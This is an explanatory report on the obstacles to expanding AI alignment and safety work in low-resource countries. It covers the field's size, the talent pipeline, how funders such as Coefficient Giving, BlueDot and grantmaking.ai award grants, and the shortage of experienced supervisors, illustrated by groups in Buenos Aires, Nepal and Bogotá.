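# Why AI alignment work is hard to scale in low-resource settings: funding, technical expertise and talent pipelines

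## AI safety work outside its main centres: terms, size and history

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also includes model testing, security, and governance aimed at preventing serious harm from AI. The field is small and young. Most of its paid work happens in a few main centres, chiefly the San Francisco Bay Area and London, because most safety organisations, funders and senior researchers are there. In recent years, people in Africa, Latin America, and South and South-East Asia have started their own groups, courses and fellowships. Most of these remain small, and some have closed.

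The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks the field works on into malicious use (cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (from unreliable answers to people losing control of a system), and systemic effects on jobs and human autonomy. The research on these risks is mostly technical. Three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 2,328 AI safety papers between 2019 and mid-2026, according to a count that used a language model to classify titles and abstracts. The largest group, 657 papers, is on interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. Another 457 are on alignment training, which rewards a model for behaving as its developers intend. Red-teaming (286 papers) means attacking a model with hostile prompts to find where its safeguards fail. Scalable oversight (164) is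 the study of how to check work that is too long or too difficult for a person to judge unaided.

AI safety organisations also need people with skills other than research. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analyses three years of safety vacancies on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Research skills appeared on 43% of the postings, policy on 24%, software engineering on 21%, information security on 19%, and operations (keeping an organisation running) on 15% to 19%.

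Scaling here means more people doing competent, paid safety work in more places. A group that fills a lecture hall every month doesn't contribute to scaling if nobody in the audience finds a supervisor or a paid job. A student who leaves Nairobi to become a safety researcher in London increases the number of researchers without adding a new place where the work is done.

A low-resource setting is a place with few safety grants, few experienced researchers and few paid posts. Most such places are in the Global South, a loose term for Africa, Latin America and most of Asia, but national income is an unreliable guide to which places qualify. *AI safety*, the Emerging Technology Observatory's statistical profile of the research literature, counts 2,327 English-language articles on AI safety between 2019 and 2024 with contributors at Indian organisations. That puts India fifth in the world, just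 behind the United Kingdom and well ahead of Canada, Australia and France. Indian articles averaged 13 citations, compared with 48 for American ones, though many of the Indian articles are recent and have had less time to be cited. A count of papers does not measure safety grants or posts, so a country can have plenty of researchers and still be short of both.

Some AI safety communities outside the main centres are in wealthy countries. The directory *In-person AI safety communities*, dated 30 March 2026, has entries for Finland, the United Arab Emirates, Australia and New Zealand as well as for Argentina, Colombia and Vietnam. The Finnish group runs a weekly reading club, and the one for Australia and New Zealand is a discussion group. Their members may lack a nearby supervisor or employer, as members in Bogotá do, but they are more likely to have savings or a well-funded university to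 fall back on.

### How large the field is, and where

By September 2025, about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked at organisations devoted to AI safety. One FTE is one person's full working time, or several part-timers adding up to it. Roughly 600 worked on technical research and 500 on governance, policy and advocacy. The comparable total for 2022 was about 400. No full count for 2026 had appeared by late April that year.

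The 2025 estimate is based on organisations' websites and on guesses at how much of each staff works on safety, and it is too high in some places and too low in others. It counts 10 posts at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where a member of the centre would put the technical staff alone at about 18. It counts 25 at a broad humanities and ethics centre in Cambridge, of which perhaps a quarter belong in the total. It also leaves out many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without joining a safety organisation. The missing academics are probably the largest omission, since only 150 of 954 safety papers from the 2026 conferences had a visible link to a known safety organisation or funder. In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guessed more loosely that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic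 flight.

The number of people working on alignment itself is smaller still, and depends on the definition. *PSA*, a June 2026 post by two safety researchers who do not work on alignment, counts only direct attempts to align systems far more capable than people, and names just a handful of teams. A commenter replied that work on today's models, such as training them to be honest, is likely to carry over to stronger ones, and on that broader definition put direct alignment work at "a few hundred people". The disagreement matters for low-resource settings because a programme there may describe its subject as alignment while most of its graduates go on to test models or write policy.

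No reliable count by country exists. The list of organisations behind the 1,100 figure omits AI Safety South Africa, AI Safety Asia and the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, so it cannot be used to measure how much work is done outside the main centres. The remaining proxies are papers and job advertisements.

According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, the United States contributed to 21% of the articles, China to 12%, Germany to 5%, and the United Kingdom and India to 4% each. No African or Latin American country is in the top ten. These percentages imply about 56,000 articles in six years, far more than 1,100 people could write, so the Observatory must be using a much wider definition of safety than the organisations do. Its figures show where related expertise exists but are weak evidence of where people have jobs in the field.

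Job advertisements give some indication of where AI safety work is done. In *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, a forum discussion from before mid-2024, one participant counted 112 AI safety and policy roles on the 80,000 Hours board: 61 in San Francisco, 16 in London, and 35 everywhere else, including remote work. The later analysis of 3,654 postings gives no full breakdown by place, but 215 of its 386 government and other public posts were at the UK AI Security Institute. AI safety institutes, whatever their names, are government bodies that test AI models and advise on their risks. Most of the other public posts were also in the United States or Britain, with a few in Singapore, Australia and the European Union. An English-language job board whose staff choose what to list will miss some local posts, but it is very unlikely to miss enough to change this pattern.

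Within the Global South, AI safety work is also concentrated in a few countries. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, a 2025 paper, finds meaningful national activity in only five African states: Kenya, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa.

### The steps from first contact to a paid post

The talent pipeline is the series of steps a person takes from first hearing of AI safety to earning a living in it. Field-building means bringing people into the field and supporting them along the way, rather than doing the research itself. The steps are listed below in their usual order, though some people skip or repeat steps.

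| Step | What the person does | What the step consumes |
|---|---|---|
| First exposure | Attends a talk, a meet-up or a hackathon (a weekend in which teams attempt a small project) | An organiser's time, a room, publicity |
| Course | Reads and discusses a set curriculum, usually for five to eight weeks | Discussion leaders, teaching material, the participant's evenings |
| First project | Tries a small piece of research or policy writing over some weeks | Feedback from someone who has done research, a little computing power |
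| Supervised research | Works for months under an experienced researcher, usually on a fellowship | Living money, the supervisor's hours, more computing power, sometimes travel and a visa |
| Paid post | Joins a safety organisation, university, company or government body | A salary that lasts for years, senior staff to manage the newcomer, a legal employer |

Large hackathons take place in many cities at once, and each physical venue is a site, which organisers often call a "hub". A fellowship is a fixed period of supervised research, and a stipend is the payment for living costs that usually comes with it. Compute is the computing power, mostly from graphics chips, needed to run or train AI models.

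AI Safety Nepal planned the first four steps on a small scale in 2026. According to the group's appeal on Manifund, a site where donors back small charitable projects, more than 70 people applied within a week for an opening event with 50 places. A five-week course would follow, in discussion groups of five, and each participant would develop a research or policy project in the final weeks. The organisers would then choose the three to five most promising projects and support them with mentoring and compute for three months. They budgeted $5,527 for the course and nearly the same amount, $5,500, for mentoring the few chosen projects. After that, they planned to direct participants to established research fellowships run from abroad.

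The early steps cost little partly because a local group can borrow an existing programme. *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer*, an invitation to local organisers, offered an eight-week course and an optional four-week project, along with templates, training for discussion leaders and help with publicity. It reported that 63% of participants in earlier rounds had completed them. This is the organisers' own figure for a conversion rate, which usually means the share of people at one step who reach the next but here means the share who finish the step they are on. A high rate can overstate the effect of a programme whose participants would have entered the field anyway. A programme's counterfactual effect, the difference it made compared with what participants would have done without it, is much harder to measure.

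Supervised research is the first step that volunteers cannot run in their spare time. AI Safety South Africa relied on several partners to run a fellowship in Cape Town on cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems and people can work together. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, the foundation provided money and research oversight, two other funds provided money, the company Lambda provided compute, and the University of Cape Town and the research organisation Principles of Intelligence also collaborated.

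Even in the main centres, it is hard to get a first job in AI safety. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) took 69 open roles directly from the hiring systems of eight safety organisations in June 2026 and judged 6% of them open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. The sample is small, and many jobs are never advertised publicly. A group that wants to create its own jobs needs a legal entity that can accept grants. Many new groups have none and use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers the money for a fee.

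### Growth, crisis and wider attention

One field-builder divides the recent history of this work in low- and middle-income countries into three phases, based on experience with a talent programme for Brazilian students and conversations with dozens of organisers elsewhere. This account reflects how the people running projects saw events, and does not include a count of how many projects stopped.

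Until November 2022, funding was fairly easy to find, even for experiments, and many projects in these countries began in that period. Their founders were often generalists from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. They tended to present AI as one of several threats to future generations, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This argument was awkward to make in countries with more visible and pressing problems, so some organisers avoided it. Others cited Covid-19 as a supposedly remote risk that had disrupted schools, hospitals and economic growth.

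The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had become major donors to AI safety, then collapsed, and a considerable part of the field's money disappeared with it. Other grantmakers became slower and more cautious. Experimental projects probably suffered most, including many of those outside the main centres. Scandals over racism and sexual harassment involving prominent people in the movement did further damage, and there are anecdotes from Brazil, India and Mexico of professors warning students that the field resembled a doomsday cult.

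A funding pause of a few months does more harm where people have nothing to fall back on. Young organisers in poorer countries more often help pay their family's bills, and many feel they will get only a few chances at a career. Someone with savings can wait for a grant, but someone whose income helps pay the household's rent has to take another job, and a small project may then lose the only person who knew how to run it. Some projects received money months after the crisis began, but by then their organisers had moved on or no longer wanted to live with the uncertainty.

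The third phase began around March 2023. ChatGPT had made AI a topic of ordinary conversation, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Brazil's national news covered warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. People became more willing to discuss extreme scenarios that had sounded eccentric a few months earlier. Grants gradually resumed, but at a lower level and for projects that met a higher standard, while some people in the field warned that careless outreach could do harm. Programmes that had covered several global risks, such as Brazil's Condor Camp, focused more on AI.

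National groups are now much easier to find. Argentina has the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, with a couple of hundred members. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a 2026 map of the region by a Brazilian researcher, describes it as probably the largest such community there. AI Safety Colombia, based in Bogotá, brings together professionals and students, and *LANAIS (Latin American Network for AI Safety) kick-off* announced a network to link the region's groups. TimesLIVE's *Why Africa needs its own voice in global AI safety debate* (2025) profiled Leo Hyams and the team at AI Safety South Africa in Cape Town. AI Safety Nigeria runs governance courses for researchers, officials and practitioners. AI Safety Asia also trains people in AI governance. It has worked from Manila since 2024, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Asia (AISA)*.

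Little public information is available about some other groups. AISGE Chapter Sri Lanka's *Global network* mentions AI Safety Philippines and AI Safety East Africa as peers, and AI Assurance Standard's *Comunidades & Organizaciones* lists a hackathon mentor as affiliated with AI Safety Mexico. Neither page shows whether these groups have paid staff.

Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, were among the better-known programmes, but both have wound down. The oldest Latin American effort on the 2026 map dates only from 2022.

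## How grants are given out, and what small local groups receive

Philanthropic funding for AI safety is growing fast. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders that together gave at least $566 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest, with $409 million in 2025 and about $1 billion expected in 2026. Formerly called Open Philanthropy, it gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

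These sums are rough. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives it to another, which passes it on. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, so part of it will probably go to work on pandemics. Another $250 million is an estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation had published no list of its AI safety grants by 1 November. Even if the true figure for 2026 is a third lower, funding will have more than doubled in a year.

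Six of the thirteen funders accept general applications, and they expect to give about $142 million in 2026, less than 8% of the total. Coefficient also runs open calls on particular subjects, but it finds most of its grantees through its own research.

Nobody appears to have published a tally of safety grants by country. The closest source is Manifund's database Trace, which by November 2026 covered more than 4,900 grants worth $3.5 billion. *Announcing Trace* describes searches by organisation, funder or cause area but mentions no breakdown by place. Adding recipients' addresses would only partly show where the money goes, because a fiscal sponsor in California may hold the money of a group in Nairobi, and a European organisation may spend its grant on a training camp in Brazil. Any account of what reaches low-resource settings therefore has to draw on individual grants and funders' rules.

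In mid-2026 the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) asked donors on Manifund for $27,000 to pay 1.5 full-time-equivalent staff for six months. Coefficient's public lists show 232 grants in 2025, with a mean of about $1.76 million, 65 times BAISH's request. A few very large grants raise that mean, and Coefficient has made grants as small as $12,000. But a funder that usually makes grants in the millions designs its procedures for grants of that size.

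### From application to payment

A funder has to know that a project exists before it can fund it. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, looks for projects itself and had no open call in November 2026. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit that planned to give up to $100 million in 2026, publishes an email address but does not respond to most proposals. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which expected to give about $40 million, has no application form.

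Funders often rely on personal references. Manifund gives budgets to regrantors, who make grants at their own discretion, and encourages them to find projects, for instance by asking friends or colleagues for leads. This is quick and works well for applicants who already know people in the field, but an organiser in Lusaka can do good work for a year without any regrantor's friends or colleagues hearing of it.

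A group without such contacts can apply to a large funder mainly through open calls. The most suitable is Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, which covers courses, events and regular meet-ups. Individuals and part-time projects can apply, and grants can be small. Coefficient expects to make most decisions within three months. Organisers of university groups use a separate form.

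Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance work, which closed in January 2026, describes how the funder chose projects. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, on which Coefficient advised them to spend no more than an hour, and it aimed to reply within three weeks. Successful applicants then wrote a full proposal, which took two to six hours, and waited up to three more weeks to hear whether staff would investigate the project. In most cases Coefficient gave no feedback on the first form, so newcomers rejected at that stage had little to learn from. After the call closed, Coefficient moved more of its staff time to identifying gaps in the field itself.

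Coefficient Giving's staff considered whether a plan could plausibly reduce catastrophic risk, the applicant's track record, and how well the applicant made decisions under uncertainty. For research projects, they preferred a leader with a record of high-quality work and an established institution as host or close partner. They would make exceptions for a promising project with a narrow scope, especially if it had named advisers who knew the subject. Applicants did not need to share the staff's views on AI, though the staff thought familiarity with those views would probably help. These criteria are reasonable for a million-dollar grant, but they are harder to meet in a city where no institution works on AI safety and nobody has supervised a project in the field.

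A small budget can also rule a group out. Coefficient typically gave new governance grantees $200,000 to $2 million a year and wanted other funders to take on anything smaller, though it would still consider small projects those funders had rejected. BAISH budgeted $3,000 a month for a full-time post, so $200,000 would have paid more than five people for a year. Groups in cheaper countries can fall below such a minimum simply because their staff cost less. The capacity-building call has no such minimum, which is one reason it suits them better.

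A grant may take months to arrive after a funder approves it. To receive one from Coefficient Giving, an organisation must legally exist and have a bank account in its own name, according to the funder's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*. It does not need charitable status, but the checks are stricter without it. For an American charity, Coefficient usually searches the tax authority's database. For a foreign non-profit, American rules normally require Coefficient either to establish that the organisation is equivalent to an American charity (an equivalency determination) or to monitor how it spends the grant (expenditure responsibility). Both procedures require founding documents and commonly take 45 to 90 days. Coefficient also checks key staff and board members against American sanctions lists.

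These checks mainly delay grants and rarely stop them. More than 99% of the grants that Coefficient recommends eventually go through, and Coefficient will help translate documents. But a decision takes three months and the checks can take up to three more, so a group may wait half a year, as long as the entire period for which BAISH wanted to pay its staff.

A group that relies on a fiscal sponsor pays the sponsor's fee out of its grant. A sponsor that charged 10%, for example, would keep $2,700 of a $27,000 grant, almost a month's full-time pay at BAISH. Coefficient typically limits overheads such as rent and accounting to 15% of direct costs, or 10% at universities. On $27,000 of direct costs, 15% is about $4,000. The cost of bookkeeping and annual filings does not shrink in proportion to the grant, so the limit is harder for a small group to meet than for a large one.

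Some funders cannot make grants in certain countries. BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation that has become a large source of small grants, cannot send money to 23 countries and territories. Ten are in Africa, including the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Sudan. The list also includes China and India, which is one of the largest producers of safety papers. Indian organisations generally need government registration or permission to accept foreign donations, which may be part of the reason India is listed. Coefficient accepts applicants from any country but warns that local rules on foreign funds can delay a grant.

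The final obstacle is that grants restrict what the money can be spent on. According to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*, its small, quick grants used to exclude laptops, meals and pay for the recipient's time. An event organiser could claim the cost of a room, for example, but not a wage. Only people taking or teaching a BlueDot course could apply, and they needed money up front because BlueDot paid by reimbursement.

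### BAISH's missing salaries

BAISH, founded in 2024, held monthly events that drew 50 to 80 people. When it appealed for $27,000, it listed $33,500 in existing grants: $12,500 from Coefficient's fund for university group organisers, $15,000 from BlueDot for in-person courses, and $6,000 from Kairos, which supports student groups. BAISH said this funding covered only day-to-day expenses and that the contracts did not allow it to pay salaries.

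Sixteen volunteers ran BAISH. If each gave four hours a week, their time would add up to 1.6 full-time equivalents, slightly more than the 1.5 BAISH wanted to hire, so the total number of hours was probably not the main problem. BAISH said its main limits were seniority and time commitment. Volunteers with other jobs cannot easily spend a weekday morning at a ministry or keep track of eighty former course participants, and somebody has to coordinate the volunteers. BAISH had recently hired a part-time operations lead and some community managers, but was paying them from its directors' own donations.

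The $27,000 would pay for a part-time operations lead and a full-time community lead, who would look for talented people and build links with other organisations. With $45,000, BAISH would also hire someone to start its governance work, including research and outreach to Argentine politicians.

BAISH has since received the smaller sum from grantmaking.ai, a new platform whose founder put up $1 million for a single round of grants in July 2026. According to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*, each successful application would receive $5,000 to $50,000 through Manifund, and applicants didn't need a legal entity. Grantees had to publish quarterly progress updates. These rules removed most of the obstacles that a small foreign group meets at a large funder. The organisers chose the range for that reason, and *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes grants of this size as ones that big funders can't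 serve.

The round funded 33 of 581 applications, or 5.7%. Reviewers screened out 143 and endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed applications received nothing. BAISH's grant covers six months, and by November grantmaking.ai had not announced a second round.

### Small grants in 2026

For several years, people seeking grants of this size usually applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, who ran it, reported 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023. They accepted 37.4% of all applications. The fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, but its public database lists only 20 for 2025.

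It closed in August 2026, partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work, according to its outgoing managers. Most of the remaining $3.7 million went to people who had already applied, and about $0.9 million went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The successor's stated grant range is $10,000 to $150,000, which would suit a group like BAISH. But by 1 November it had only one full-time employee and had published no grants, and it warned on its form that replies would be slow.

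BlueDot has grown as the old fund has shrunk. By 1 November it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all of them in 2026. Its Rapid Grants now go up to $20,000 and can cover a recipient's time and living costs, according to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*. Applicants no longer need to have taken a BlueDot course, and decisions take five days on average. BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* explains that staff opened the scheme to events and community building because some of their best grants had fallen outside its original purpose of paying for computing power. They had also invited some people to apply.

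BlueDot has also taken over a Coefficient Giving programme that paid for individuals to study or retrain for work on AI and other catastrophic risks. The two organisations began judging applications together in May 2026, when Coefficient still made the final decisions and aimed to answer within six weeks. BlueDot took full charge in September, and its own career-transition grants, of up to $200,000, take 12 days on average. Most applicants benefit from the change, but those in India lose out because Coefficient now directs people who want this kind of funding to BlueDot, which cannot send money there.

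The table gives the mean grant from the main channels, calculated from published totals.

| Channel | Period | Grants | Mean grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | 232 | $1,760,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Main round, 2026 | 115 | $549,000 |
| BlueDot, for new organisations | To late 2026 | 19 | $79,000 |
| BlueDot, career transitions | To 1 November 2026 | 95 | $59,000 |
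| Manifund | January to October 2026 | 167 | $42,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $37,000 |
| grantmaking.ai | July 2026 | 33 | $30,000 |
| BlueDot, Rapid Grants | To 1 November 2026 | 1,181 | $3,000 |

Most small grants are BlueDot Rapid Grants, and the average one would pay a full-time organiser at BAISH for a month. That is enough for a weekend event or a reading group. AI Safety Nepal's $5,527 course would fit under the $20,000 ceiling, but a permanent post would not, because it costs $36,000 a year even at Argentine rates. The closest match for a permanent post is BlueDot's scheme for new organisations, which offers $20,000 to $200,000 over six to twelve months and introductions to Coefficient and Longview. The scheme had made 19 grants, and in November all ten projects it publicly invited people to take on were in biosecurity.

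Several other sources of small grants have appeared. One of Manifund's regrantors leads a $500,000 fund that aims to decide on applications within a week. Manifund's *Find funding fast* describes a microgrant programme run by Leo Gao, which had made ten grants of $10,000, mostly for technical work. In Berlin, the Global Technology Risk Foundation launched a €50 million fund in September 2026, to be spent over three to seven years. The fund has no geographic focus, requires a proposal of one to three pages, and aims to give a first answer within 21 days. It is too early to tell whom it will fund.

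Among the larger donors, only Astralis prioritises a region of the Global South. The foundation, which works from Britain, the United States and Sweden, funds AI safety capacity and international cooperation in Asia, including China, as well as work in Europe. It expected its funding to reach about $100 million in 2026, and it does not accept unsolicited requests. In its first 18 months it gave more than $30 million to a little over 15 grantees, so its typical grant is probably closer in size to Coefficient's than to Manifund's. The only Asian organisation among the grantees that Manifund names is the Singapore AI Safety Hub, in one of the richest cities in the region. None of the thirteen funders names Africa or Latin America as a focus.

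Other new funding has conditions that exclude most low-resource settings. The data company Mercor has a $5 million safety fund for researchers in the United States and Britain. The Foresight Institute, a research non-profit, strongly prefers grantees who will work in person at its spaces in San Francisco or Berlin, though it has added a community branch in Cape Town.

One of Coefficient's calls focuses on poorer countries, but it is separate from the AI safety programmes. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes $10 million to $30 million for research, policy and field-building on how AI will affect human health and wellbeing, particularly in low- and middle-income countries. Applications closed in August. The call's focus on people in those countries does not guarantee that organisations there will receive the money, and most of it would not fund alignment research.

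### The dispute over trust and references

Some field-builders complain that evaluators fund the people they can already verify. Evaluators can quickly check a publication record, a well-known employer or a mutual acquaintance, but a governance framework written for a local association takes longer to judge and may be in a language they don't read. Even without intending to exclude outsiders, funders who have to give out money quickly will tend to rely on existing contacts, and unless those contacts change, a larger budget will mostly benefit the same places. The critics want funders to judge the work itself and to send scouts to regions where they know few people.

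Few people evaluate applications. The thirteen funders have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff between them, including operations staff, and several people judge applications for more than one funder. Lowe Lundin, who heads the Transformative AI Fund, and Caleb Parikh, who advises it, are both evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a new platform that expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Ryan Kidd, who runs the MATS fellowship in Berkeley, and the trader Marcus Abramovitch are both Manifund regrantors and reviewed applications for grantmaking.ai. Some funders also share a donor. Moskovitz, who along with Tuna is Coefficient's main donor, supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its 2026 main round. An applicant rejected by one funder may therefore apply to another that has some of the same evaluators or the same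 donor.

A second criticism, about how funders evaluate applicants, comes from a critic who refereed public grants for homelessness services in the United States for five years. Applicants for those grants knew in advance that a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever could not be counted, and everyone could see the results. The critic found no comparable scoring at the main AI safety funders in 2025, and almost nobody on their grantmaking teams who had made grants outside effective altruism. The critic had a personal stake, having run a policy group that never learned what its donors expected for their money.

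Published criteria would help a group in Buenos Aires or Kampala that cannot meet a funder's staff informally to ask what they are looking for. But funders might still choose the same winners. A scoring sheet that gave thirty points for track record and twenty for an institutional partner would favour established groups as reliably as informal judgement does, though more openly. A funder can also count the outcomes of a housing grant within a year, but usually not those of a research paper or a course on catastrophic risk.

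Funders have good reason to be cautious. *Our grantmaking process*, from ARM Fund, a small fund for reducing AI risk, says that a bad investment in a start-up usually loses only the money, whereas a bad grant can do active harm. The fund tries to screen out such grants and to avoid people who might commit academic fraud. References are one of the few quick ways to do this, but they can miss problems. In October 2026, for example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommendation three days after announcing its results, because of public statements by the recipient that the fund had not known about.

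Careful checking is also expensive relative to a small grant. If Coefficient gave away its $1 billion in $27,000 grants, it would have to make about 37,000 of them, or nearly 500 for each of its 75 full-time-equivalent staff working on AI safety. Its staff could not investigate applications at that rate. Small grants therefore need either much lighter checks or many more evaluators, and local evaluators may also be better at judging local work.

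Open calls bring in many applications that are weak or hard to judge. For example, grantmaking.ai screened out 143 applications, a quarter of the total. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog's grant programme, which covers many fields, funded 42 of 654 applications. The evaluators turned down some good ideas because they could not assess them in enough depth to feel comfortable. This was responsible, but an applicant whom they already knew would have needed less evaluation.

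Manifund argues that relying on personal judgement can find good projects early. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) gives the example of Timaeus, a research group that started in 2023 with $143,000 from four regrantors. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which won a $160 million grant from Coefficient. This is good evidence that insiders can recognise promising people before larger funders do. But it provides no evidence about the people the regrantors never met, and Manifund chose the example while raising money for the same programme.

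BAISH's grant is consistent with both explanations. A small panel that included the head of a Berkeley fellowship picked BAISH, a group in Argentina, from 581 applicants, so distance alone did not rule it out. But by then BAISH had members working at organisations the reviewers knew, and Coefficient and BlueDot had both funded it before. A group with equally good organisers but no such references might have done worse. Acceptance rates by country, adjusted for experience, would help to separate the two explanations, but no funder appears to publish them.

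### Organisers' time

The organiser of a 2026 hackathon site in Bogotá concluded that local work was limited by organiser time rather than by talent or money. The event cost about $3,430, or $104 for each of the 33 people who came, and 179 people had applied for roughly 40 places. The organiser had a full-time job and had to do all the outreach, mentoring and follow-up on nights and weekends.

The figures partly support this, since many people wanted to take part and the direct costs were low. But the $3,430 excludes the organiser's unpaid labour. If the six weeks of preparation took up half of each working week, that labour was worth about $2,100 at BAISH's rate of $3,000 a month, and the true cost was closer to $170 a person. The organiser also asked for funding to do the work full-time. A salary would relieve the shortage of time, so the problem is partly a lack of money, even if no single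 event is expensive.

Bogotá had many capable beginners but few experienced people. The strongest technical mentors were available only online, because most of Colombia's leading specialists in the field live abroad. AI Safety Colombia was still looking for an experienced co-director. Participants paid for their own mobile data and graphics chips during the weekend, so even small sums mattered.

Even with money for salaries, a group may struggle to hire. BAISH thought that if its project failed, the most likely cause would be not finding the right person, and it had one good candidate in mind. Experienced people would find it hard to leave a secure job for a six-month contract, but most small grants last about that long or are too small to pay anyone for longer. Groups that have had no outside funding, such as AI Safety East Africa, depend on people who can afford to work for nothing.

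## Experienced supervisors, computing power and access to models

A salary would free an organiser's evenings, but the organiser's recruits would still need an experienced supervisor, computing power for experiments, and access to the models they want to study. A small grant can usually buy computing power and model access, but not many hours of an experienced supervisor's time, because there are too few supervisors even in San Francisco and London.

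### What a supervisor adds to a course

Choosing which experiment to run is much harder to teach in a course than how to run one. Nanda (2025), in *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, calls this skill research taste, meaning the intuitions that let an experienced researcher come up with good ideas and predict which are promising. These intuitions develop slowly because a researcher may work for months before finding out whether an idea was any good. Nanda, who supervises fellows at MATS, advises beginners to rely on someone else's judgement at first, for instance by getting a problem from a mentor or extending an existing paper a little.

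Beginners who choose a problem alone often choose one that is too hard. At Chile's first AI safety hackathon, in 2023, 77% of the teams initially picked one of two open problems from a prize competition, regardless of experience, and quickly got stuck. The organisers had also offered easier problems.

A supervisor can also catch a flawed experiment early. One published method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to work because it used a meaningful direction in the model's internal activity. Other researchers later found that a random direction worked just as well. That comparison is easy to run, but a beginner has to know that it is necessary. Nanda says beginners also tend to become confident in their ideas before they learn to doubt the bad ones, and he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. Part of its value is that someone outside the project can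 press the student to give up on an approach that isn't working.

Researchers need more than a literature search to judge whether a result is new. Nanda thinks AI-assisted searches leave them little excuse for repeating published work. But when a reader asked how a beginner could tell a new finding from one experts consider obvious, he replied that this was a matter of research taste and that newcomers shouldn't worry about it yet. A student without a supervisor may spend a summer confirming something specialists already assumed.

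Good supervision can help people progress much faster. Nanda reports that people completely new to interpretability often publish a paper at a leading conference after a few months with him. His application process is very selective, so some of them would have done well anyway.

After the project, the supervisor can vouch for the student. MATS Research, the organisation behind the fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They most trusted direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague whose standards they knew. Ordinary academic references counted for little, because professors praise nearly all their students. A professor in Kampala may therefore teach research well but be unable to help a student get hired by an organisation that has never heard of the professor. Introductions matter too. Sci Steps, a mentoring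 scheme, lists them as one of three things a mentor provides, along with practical help on applications and advice on research direction.

Policy work depends more on local knowledge than technical research does. Beginners have to learn how a particular government makes decisions, and the people MATS Research interviewed thought much of this could be learned only through mentoring and internships inside institutions. A former Colombian official can teach how Colombia's government works better than a researcher in London can. At the 2026 hackathon in Bogotá, the governance mentors attended in person, but the best technical mentors did not. A country may therefore have good supervisors for work on its own AI policy well before it has any for technical alignment research.

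### A shortage in the main centres too

Organisations in the main centres have more supervisors but also more people to supervise. MATS Research heard in interviews that each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the guidance falls. Even organisations with money to spend turn down promising beginners because nobody has time to train them, and they prefer to hire people who can already work alone. These are impressions from a small number of conversations, and MATS has an interest in the conclusion because it raises money to train researchers.

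*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations had published about hiring over three years, also finds that the field is short of senior researchers who can mentor others, though it relies partly on the MATS interviews. It forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. That is three or four fellows for each of the roughly 600 full-time equivalents in technical research at safety organisations. Some mentors work at universities and are not counted in the 600, but many of those counted are too junior to supervise anyone.

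Groups in low-resource settings compete for experienced supervisors' time. If a researcher in London spends an hour with a student in Accra, a London fellowship cannot use that hour, and the fellowship can offer the researcher an office, a shared time zone and the chance to hire its students afterwards.

The other possible source is local academics. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, 2026) reports that Africa produces less than 5% of the world's AI research and retains relatively few professors who specialise in AI. Heavy teaching loads and limited funding also often leave academics in the Global South little capacity for sustained collaboration, according to AI4GS's *AI for the Global South*, written by more than 40 researchers and practitioners who met in Abu Dhabi in December 2025.

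A machine-learning professor with no background in AI safety could still catch most errors in an experiment. India publishes many related papers, so it may have many people who could supervise the technical side of a project, even if few of them could say which safety questions matter or recommend a student to a safety organisation. Nanda also warns that many mentors are not great researchers and that some have poor research taste, which applies everywhere.

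### Supervision at a distance

The largest remote scheme is SPAR, which pairs beginners with mentors for three-month, part-time projects. In spring 2026 it offered more than 130 projects, with mentors from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford, MIT and many other organizations. Most projects take 5 to 20 hours a week. Participants need no visa and can keep their jobs, so the format suits people who support a family.

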